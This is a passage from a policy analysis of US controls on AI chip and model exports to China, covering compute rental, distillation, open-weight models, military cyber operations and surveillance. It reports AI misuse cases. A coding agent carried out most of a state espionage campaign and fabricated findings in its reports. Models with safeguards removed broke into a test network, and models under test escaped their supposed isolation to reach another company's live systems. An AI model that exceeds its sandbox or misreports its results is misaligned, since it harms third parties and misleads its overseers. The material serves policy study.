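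A shortage of chips would not keep Chinese customers from renting compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts sales to China, sales to companies with no cloud business and chips set aside for American frontier developers. That leaves about 9 million for rent, of which Chinese customers would need only about 7%.

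### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an interim final rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to provide a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. An operator that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later takes on such a customer. BIS will review applications case by case.

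BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them less dangerous. But the same chips can also train a language model, so the operator would have to know which job its customer was running.

According to Morrison Foerster, a data centre crosses the threshold when it provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance to the companies concerned. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, which is few by the standards of frontier developers but still useful. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, 760 H200s could match Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in a little over five months. Sites that share work over a network count as one, but a developer could still rent below the threshold at several unconnected sites and run separate experiments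 at each.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore keep buying chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Commerce Department can add other countries, and it has threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion.

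Companies face three dates:

- 21 December 2026: Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect must arrive.
- 19 January 2027: Public comments close.
- 17 February 2027: Data centres that were already providing significant compute to the companies concerned must have a licence to continue, or they risk losing future exports.

Companies reacted before any of these deadlines. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the firm's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may return once operators have licences.

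If data centres that lose Chinese tenants sell their chips to smugglers, the rule could also help smuggling for a while. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes a surge of B300s for sale, which the seller GPU Mart attributed to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

Another gap, Nanos and colleagues note, is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A sale within the country is not an export, so BIS's rule does not cover it. The Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access.

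Renting chips is still easier to stop than smuggling them. Officials who discover a smuggled server in Shenzhen can do nothing about it, but an operator can cut off a tenant the same day. The tenant also needs the chips for months and pays every month, which gives investigators more chances to notice the arrangement. A Chinese company can conceal its identity by renting through a shell company, but a shell company that wants 10,000 chips will attract scrutiny.

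### Distillation

A developer that can't get enough chips can save some work through distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's answers. Answers that include the reasoning steps are especially useful because the new model can learn the method as well as the result.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had done this with its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to disguise their access to OpenAI's models, but it gave no comparable count.

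Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and outsiders cannot easily check the attribution because only the companies can see the account records. The company that found 16 million exchanges also does not know how many it missed.

Experiments show that distillation can greatly improve a particular skill. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. The smaller model solved 73% of problems on a hard mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained through extensive practice, without R1's examples, solved 47%. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 examples, with reasoning from a Google model. Their model's score on the same contest rose from 27% to 57%, partly because they also made it reason for longer.

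Distillation is less effective for copying a whole model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its confident style but improved little on tasks that their training examples did not cover. DeepSeek also concluded that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and more computing. A company that relies on distillation can follow the leaders closely, but it will have trouble overtaking them. None of these experiments measures how many months a Chinese frontier developer gains from distillation.

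The number of examples matters less than their quality. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. But 16 million is twenty times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its smaller model. A limit on how much each customer can ask would therefore have to be very strict to prevent useful copying, and it would annoy legitimate customers before it became that strict.

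Developers can check identities, look for accounts that ask suspiciously similar questions and share what they find with one another. They can also hide the model's reasoning and show only a summary, as OpenAI has done since 2024, though this makes mistakes harder for honest users to trace. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those it banned. Developers can make such a network more expensive to run, but they would have to stop selling access to anyone who might pass on the answers to end distillation completely.

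### Open-weight models

Export controls are weakest against open-weight models, because anyone can download them once they are released. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, analyzes downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese models had about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's software may fetch the same model thousands of times while another company downloads it once and serves millions of people.

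Open American models helped Chinese developers early on. The start-up 01.AI built its first model in 2023 on the published design of Meta's Llama. American developers could still stop publishing new weights, but the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so China would lose little. Russia and Iran would also lose little as long as Chinese developers keep publishing.

Chip controls still limit how widely a country can use a model that anyone can download, because running a large model takes many chips. Even if each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up only half a byte, together they fill 1,400 gigabytes, and an H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Ten H200s could barely hold the model, with almost no room left for users' requests. A ministry or a large company can manage that, but serving millions of people takes thousands of chips.

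The supply of Chinese models also depends on the Chinese government. Reports in 2026 suggested that Beijing may restrict China's best models. It already has a legal basis in its list of technologies that companies may not export without permission. In 2020 it added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses to that list, which gave it a say over any sale of the app.

Chinese officials have reasons both to keep releasing free models and to restrict them. Free models win foreign users and make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. But a free model that can break into networks is as available to China's adversaries as to its friends, and American developers can study its methods. If Beijing did restrict new releases, Russia and Iran would depend on Chinese permission or on older models, and American refusals would matter more to them. The argument that denial is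 pointless because free Chinese models are always available therefore depends on a policy that Beijing could change, although it could not take back models that people had already downloaded.

### Stopping access or raising its price

No American control has completely stopped access by any of these routes, so the critics are right if a control has to do that to succeed. But a control can also be worthwhile if it delays the technology and makes it more expensive, and chip controls have done better by that standard.

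According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a budget that would buy 3,000 chips legally can buy only 1,500 to 2,000. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, so assembling a large cluster of matching chips is slow. Moonshot warned that losing overseas compute would at least double the time between its releases, which suggests that rented chips are hard to replace.

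Smugglers can still replace a good deal of what a ban removes. Chinese companies bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s, in roughly a year before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips by July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100 equivalents. The smuggled chips were worth less than 25% of an average quarter's H20 sales but provided about 80% as much raw computing power. Comparing raw computing power understates what the ban removed, because companies bought the H20 largely for its fast memory. Some of the smuggling would also have happened without the ban.

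Higher prices and delays matter most to buyers who need a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, so a developer that wanted 200,000 would have needed most of them. An army or spy agency that wants a few hundred can pay double and get them within weeks.

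## Military use by the recipient

The United States introduced its chip controls in 2022 largely out of concern that China's armed forces would use the chips. The argument behind them has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI gives a real military advantage.
2. The rival's armed forces would use what the exporter supplies.
3. They could not get the same thing elsewhere.
4. Exports therefore strengthen them.

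All three premises have to hold for the same product. For example, a hacking unit may benefit from a model it could have downloaded anyway, or an army may lack a chip it has no good use for.

### Cyber operations

The fullest public account of a state using a frontier model in a live operation is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group misused Anthropic's coding agent to target technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking into it. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operators for two to ten minutes.

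If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations, but the real gain was probably smaller because the operators had to check the model's results. Its reports often exaggerated findings and sometimes contained fabricated ones, such as credentials that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among roughly 30 targets, and nobody knows how many the group would have managed without AI.

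Models have improved a great deal since then. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company. Over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 an attempt. None finished it, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Experts had reviewed its security design, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. Their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's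 fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The network had no security team watching it, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions, and a better one to what an army could do with stolen weights or a future open-weight model of similar skill.

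A second evaluator, Irregular, also found a large improvement (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Woodward and Rogoyski argued earlier in 2026 that AI campaigns had so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software, and that AI did not yet create a way into well-maintained networks. Zero Energy casts doubt on the second point but does not settle it, because the network it tested had no defenders. They also describe a real accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. An army that used such models would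 gain this ability but would also have to control it.

### Intelligence analysis and targeting

Intelligence services collect far more than they can read, and AI can help them sort through it. After breaking into one technology company, Anthropic's model searched the databases, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by intelligence value. Armies also want machine translation, transcription of intercepted speech and summaries of foreign news. No public study measures how much these uses improve their analysis.

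The best-known figure on AI targeting comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses a system called Maven to combine satellite images and other data. Emelia Probasco reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. But Maven then relied mostly on image recognition, so the figure is stronger evidence of the usefulness of military AI in general than of frontier models.

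Evidence from wars is harder to interpret. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, points to Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of their 2025 war as a new kind of individual targeting. Human agents, intercepted calls and aircraft all contributed to those strikes, and Feith does not say how much AI contributed. Results invented by AI are also more dangerous in war than in espionage, because a commander who receives a false target may kill the wrong people, while an operator who receives a false password can try another.

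### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to give its armed forces the benefit of civilian technology and talent. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence planning. The government has made it easier for civilian companies to compete for military contracts, partly to improve an inefficient defence industry. Officials now use the term less often in public, but their goals appear unchanged.

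The policy does not make every Chinese company a military supplier. To see which organisations do supply the military, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. Older defence suppliers still took 11 of the top 15 places.

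Most of the private companies were not under US sanctions, so checking a buyer's name against a sanctions list would often turn up nothing. The contracts were small, however. Those with a published value averaged about $256,000 and totaled $535.5 million, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. These figures exclude secret contracts, which may be the important ones.

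The number of notices from May to December rose about 20%, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. Other counts use different definitions, so they cannot be used to extend this trend. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where McFaul and colleagues work, had earlier found 343 AI contracts among 66,000 procurement records from 2020. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) identified 1,617 tenders since 2020 by searching for two Chinese words for "smart".

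*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studies what the PLA wants AI for, using more than 9,000 of its public requests for proposals. PLA units asked for software to track ships using several kinds of sensor, pick out submarines in sonar recordings, forecast political unrest from news reports and translate Ukrainian documents. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers could not tell whether any of the projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them. Many of the tools are narrow and would not need a frontier model.

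### Nvidia chips and DeepSeek models in the PLA

Probasco and colleagues found requests for Nvidia and AMD chips and for DeepSeek's models. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties, had bought six Nvidia A100 chips after the United States restricted them. It also reported that a PLA unit in Wuxi had sought three A100s and one H100. Feith cites a later Reuters report that two universities close to the PLA had bought Supermicro servers. Both universities were already on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology.

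DeepSeek is a clearer case of military use. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, presented a self-driving military vehicle that ran on a DeepSeek model. In June, a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services. The PLA would not need the company's help to use its models, because anyone can download the weights.

DeepSeek trained the model behind its early success on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 export rules and could legally sell to China until October 2023. The military therefore got a free model trained on chips exported for civilian use. A ban on chip sales to military users does not prevent this, because the military gets the model without buying any chips.

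### China's stated position

Chinese officials are open about their interest in military AI. China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to support command, war-gaming and weapons. But officials describe the country's defence policy as purely defensive, and in a 2021 paper for the United Nations China urged governments to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. The government also denies sponsoring cyberattacks and says it prosecutes hackers.

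Chinese officials call cooperation between armies and private companies normal, and they accuse the United States of using national security as a pretext to hold back China's development. They are right that such cooperation is common. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon awarded four American AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. This makes military use in China more plausible, since any large army will probably use the best commercial AI it can get. An exporter can therefore expect the PLA to use its products even if China's aims are defensive.

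### How many chips an army needs

Nvidia disputes that the PLA depends on American chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN in July 2025 that China's military could not rely on them because the United States might cut them off at any time, and that China already had plenty of computing capacity. In January 2026 the company said that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare".

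Simple arithmetic supports Nvidia's position for modest use. The DeepSeek model of early 2025 has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they fit on eight of Huawei's 910C chips, with memory left over to serve users. A thousand copies would need 8,000 chips, or 4% of the 200,000 that the Trump administration thought Huawei could make in 2025. The A100 purchases that Reuters found involved even fewer chips.

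An army that wants agents to watch video feeds and search networks around the clock could use far more chips than one that wants a chatbot for staff officers. If a server with eight chips can run 50 AI agents at once, then 100,000 of the PLA's two million members would need 16,000 chips to keep one agent each working. Ten agents each would take 160,000 chips, or 80% of the same estimate of Huawei's output. The figure of 50 agents is a guess, and other estimates of Huawei's output are four or five times as high.

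An export ban would probably not leave the PLA short of chips, because in a crisis the Chinese government could give it first claim on every chip in the country. The ban would then mostly take compute away from online shops, start-ups, and any civilian AI developers the government did not also protect.

Chip imports can help the PLA even if it uses no American chips, which weakens Nvidia's argument that an army would avoid foreign chips. If Tencent imports 100,000 H200s, it needs fewer chips from Huawei, and the PLA can buy those instead. The PLA has also requested Nvidia and AMD chips, so it has not always avoided foreign ones.

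Imported chips probably matter more for training models than for running them. Smith and Burack (2025), in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, report that DeepSeek delayed a model after persistent trouble training it on Chinese chips, which were unstable and had slow connections and weaker software. They also quote its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said that the company's problem had been chip bans rather than money. Smith and Burack favour controls, as Feith does, but Liang's complaint is good evidence because he runs a company that the controls restrict. If controls slow DeepSeek down, the PLA gets DeepSeek's next model later, however many chips the PLA itself owns.

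The PLA can replace finished models more easily than training chips, since it can use Chinese models that are about half a year behind. That delay matters most in cyber operations, where the Astra models always solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model in the British and American tests, was well behind even the American models of July. AISI warns that its estimates of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skill may not hold for the most recent jumps by closed models.

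In 2025 the espionage group could have used a free Chinese model in private, but it chose an American one whose developer could monitor the group and cut off its access. The group presumably thought the American model was enough of an improvement to be worth that risk.

### Horowitz's theory of military adoption

An army can have a technology without being able to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argues that two things decide which militaries adopt an innovation. One is the cost per unit, which depends partly on whether civilian industry already makes the parts. The other is how much the organisation must change its training, its promotions and its idea of what its job is. Such changes are easier for organisations that experiment a lot, define their purpose broadly and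 are fairly young.

Aircraft carriers are expensive and require a new kind of navy, so few countries have operated them well. Nuclear weapons are also expensive but require less reorganisation, and several rich states acquired them once they had the means. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits and fights. Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not.

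In a 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to AI. If civilian companies drive progress and sell the results widely, the cost to each army falls, AI spreads quickly, and being first brings only a brief advantage. If the best systems need scarce computing power or specialised military development, fewer armies have them and the leaders keep their advantage for longer. Export controls are meant to keep the cost high for a particular country.

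The theory implies that exports can relieve a shortage of money or equipment but cannot reform an army. The PLA's record on reform is mixed. It experiments widely and hires new suppliers, but many of its requests exclude companies less than three years old, and Xi's purges of senior officers and procurement officials have disrupted the institutions that buy and approve equipment. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA wants AI to help commanders decide partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. Officers with poor judgement may also fail to notice when the software is wrong.

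A hacking unit faces fewer obstacles. The group that misused Anthropic's agent combined a commercial model with mostly free, widely available tools and a little human supervision. It needed little money and no new doctrine. The same export can therefore add to a spy agency's power within weeks but to a navy's only after years of training, by which time the product may be out of date. In the formula U = V − kP, an official would immediately assign a high P to frontier cyber model access, but would need evidence of organisational change before assigning a high P to a battle-planning tool.

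### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Knowledge can also be exported without transferring a chip or model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

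The companies told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them. They did not name any affected algorithm and are not publishing their methods. Both will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US warnings from 2 December that seem to conflict. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while a statement by three agencies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but very few people know how to exploit them.

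If the method is as powerful as the NSA's warning suggests, it would be very useful to a rival's spies and almost useless to its civilians, so even a cosmopolitan government would keep it secret. But banks in Shanghai can read the warning as easily as banks in London and learn that they should switch, and the warning doesn't reveal how to break in.

It is harder to say whether the companies should look for such weaknesses at all. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, defends the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), arguing that cryptography earns trust by surviving attempts to break it and that slowing legitimate researchers would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser supports careful disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances*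 (2026), she sees the findings as a reason to prepare faster rather than as proof that current encryption is failing.

To see when this argument works, suppose an American company can find a flaw now, a Chinese company would find it independently in six months, and a bank needs 12 months to switch after a warning.

| Policy | Rival can use the flaw from | Bank is safe from | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
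| Warn the public, withhold the method | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 |
| Slow the research by three months, then do the same | Month 6 | Month 15 | 9 |
| Publish the method at once | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 |

Slowing the research leaves the bank with three fewer months of safety because the rival does not slow down too. If the rival would need five years to find the flaw, the delay does no harm, and the research mainly creates a secret for someone to steal. The case for continuing therefore depends on how soon others would find the flaw. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that it would be soon, although the statement does not make clear whether they found the same ones. Chinese developers are also only about half a year behind in general capability.

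Switching to new cryptography does not protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored. In one request that Probasco and colleagues found, the PLA sought AI to test encryption methods, including what was probably a standard that Japan's government used until 2013. They think the PLA may want to read stored messages as well as current traffic. Keeping codebreaking methods secret protects people for as long as the contents of those stored messages remain sensitive.

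Keeping the method secret also achieves little if a customer can use the same model to rediscover it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent this. They could not strengthen the safeguards on a model once its weights were published or stolen.

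## Repressive use by the recipient

The chips and models that would help a rival's army could also help its police and censors stop people from criticising or opposing the government. The formula U = V + wC − kP leaves this out, because P includes only the power that the rival can use against the exporter.

### What AI changes for an authoritarian government

An authoritarian government needs to find its opponents, control what people read and anticipate protests. Without computers, this takes a huge number of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informants in a country of 16 million. At the same ratio, China would need about 24 million staff and informants.

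The people who carry out repression also have to be loyal. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing, and the authorities had to replace him. A government that relies on software depends on fewer people who might refuse. But it needs to control the software, since a foreign company can make its model reject requests from the police.

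Predicting dissent is hard because so few people ever organise a protest. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 10 million residents will organise one this year, and a system classifies 99% of people correctly. It flags 990 organisers and about 100,000 people who have no such plans. If each file takes an officer two hours to check, 100 officers would need a year to check them all. If a language model reads the files first and leaves five minutes of work on each, four or five officers can do it in the same time. The government can then follow up every prediction, even though the predictions are no more accurate than before. A government that doesn't answer to independent courts may also be willing to watch or detain everyone flagged.

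The same facial recognition system can find a murderer or a protester, and its exporter has no say in which the police look for. The Chinese government says its surveillance protects the public from crime and terrorism, and cites attacks such as the one at Kunming railway station in 2014, when assailants with knives killed 31 people. Police in democracies also use facial recognition, and few people object when it finds a murderer.

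### The "AI-tocracy" study

The best evidence on whether AI reduces protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which combines three sets of Chinese records. News reports cover 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, including protests, demands and threats. A database of nearly three million government purchases includes 28,023 contracts between public security agencies, such as the police, and facial-recognition companies. Software registrations show what 7,837 of these companies produced.

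Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both increases.

To test whether unrest led police to buy software, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it gives police no separate reason to buy software. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Purchases rose even more after unrest predicted this way, by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

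The effect of AI on protest was harder to estimate. Troubled places buy more AI, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest where the police already own more AI. In simplified form, their estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI) + other terms

Where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the same increase in weather raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, a quarter less. Police with both more AI and more high-resolution cameras reduced the effect by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

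AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no comparable effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run or modern local governments. The result also barely changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring. With all their controls, the reduction is 28%, but the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about 2% to 54%. The measure of unrest also relies on news reports, so if police with more AI were better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent reduction would not be real. That is less likely because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them.

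Police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some of the only direct evidence that AI lets governments maintain political control with fewer people.

The companies that sold the systems also benefited. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts can give a company access to data on enormous numbers of faces. A contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. These companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contracts came from other agencies in places with similar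 unrest, although very few companies exported at all.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can strengthen each other, but they do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their results mean that an exporter would find it hard to separate a company's civilian work from its police work. For example, a chip sold for a shopping app may help a company whose best data comes from the police.

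### Language models in censorship and surveillance

Police can use facial recognition to identify people who attended a protest and language models to read what people wrote about it. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of China's online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. The researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for human censors and concluded that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement.

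Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring their own services, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell them to smaller companies. The government is also encouraging courts to use AI to draft paperwork and recommend judgements and sentences. Ryan and colleagues warn that this could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal.

American developers have seen parts of this system through their own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how the company banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, one province had 300 people working on such operations. Their tactics included posting a fake obituary of a dissident, filing false complaints to get accounts suspended and posing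 as US immigration officials to frighten someone living in America.

OpenAI could not confirm most of the user's claims, but it found online posts that matched several of them, including the obituary. The operations often failed. For example, videos attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi had only a handful of views each. The harassment of individuals may have done more harm, since the user reported that some dissidents posted less or gave up. The number of staff suggests that the operations still needed people, even to write abusive messages.

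Another user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim ethnic group from Xinjiang in western China. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the user asked only for a proposal and that the company did not know whether anyone had built the system.

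More recent cases involve more than paperwork. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, one office was producing thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In a Chinese case, operators had Anthropic's Claude rate how politically sensitive people's posts were and pick out individuals for what they called "control". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

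These companies have an interest in showing that they catch misuse. They also see only their own customers, so they learn little about a police force that runs a Chinese model on its own computers.

### What foreign technology adds

American companies helped build China's surveillance system long before ChatGPT. An Associated Press investigation, published by Fortune (2025), found that they had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, despite repeated warnings about how the buyers were using it.

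The most serious case is Xinjiang, where researchers estimate that the authorities detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims from 2017. China described the camps as vocational training centres for countering extremism. AP reports that IBM's agents in China sold i2, a program for finding links between people, to the Xinjiang police and the Ministry of State Security in the 2010s. The software at the centre of the detentions came from Landasoft, a Chinese company. According to The Independent, the freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained a large set of Landasoft's emails and a database, and Chinese corporate records showed the company's links to IBM. AP reporters checked the material against phone numbers and public records.

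This is good evidence of what American companies sold, but it can't show what the police would have done without those products. American products probably mattered more in the early years, when China had fewer alternatives. By the time of the AI-tocracy study, Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy. iFlyTek, a Chinese speech and language company, has been on the US Entity List since 2019 because of its role in Xinjiang, but Ryan and colleagues still identify it as a major supplier of language-model systems for Chinese police, courts and prisons.

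Frontier models currently seem to add little to most of this work. Axios reports that none of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involved the company's most powerful models, although those models were newer, so customers had had less time to misuse them. OpenAI's police-linked user described teams that had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, the operation apparently went ahead without it.

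Censoring text also takes little compute. If people in a country write a billion public posts a day, averaging 50 tokens each, and one chip running a small model can process 10,000 tokens a second, about 60 chips could screen every post. Analyzing video takes far more. If the police wanted a model to describe what was happening on 10 million street cameras, and one chip could handle 20 of them, they would need 500,000 chips. That is two and a half times the Trump administration's estimate of Huawei's output for 2025. The speeds are guesses, and plain face matching needs much less compute, but imported chips could clearly matter for detailed video analysis on this scale.

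Foreign models might also help the Chinese state monitor communications in minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models were not good enough to do this in languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Few companies want to spend heavily on such small markets, so the Chinese state is paying for specialised models. A foreign model that handled these languages well would help Uyghurs and Tibetans who want to use AI in their own language, but it could also save the state years of work.

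The form of access also affects how much a supplier can do about repressive use. OpenAI could refuse a request, ban the user and publish what it had learned, but Nvidia can do none of these things once it has sold a chip.

### Whether uncensored models would help citizens

Access to foreign AI could also weaken an authoritarian government. A citizen who can ask an uncensored chatbot about a banned subject no longer depends on the official account. If enough people do this, censorship becomes less effective.

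The best test of this idea predates chatbots. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used tools to get around censorship. They randomly chose 963 of the rest to receive such a tool, which normally cost $25 a month, free for 18 months from December 2015. They also encouraged 650 of these students to read foreign news, first with newsletters and then with four quizzes that paid $2.50 for each correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which China blocks.

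Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those given a free video subscription at the same time activated the subscription. Fewer than 5% of the tool's active users regularly read foreign news.

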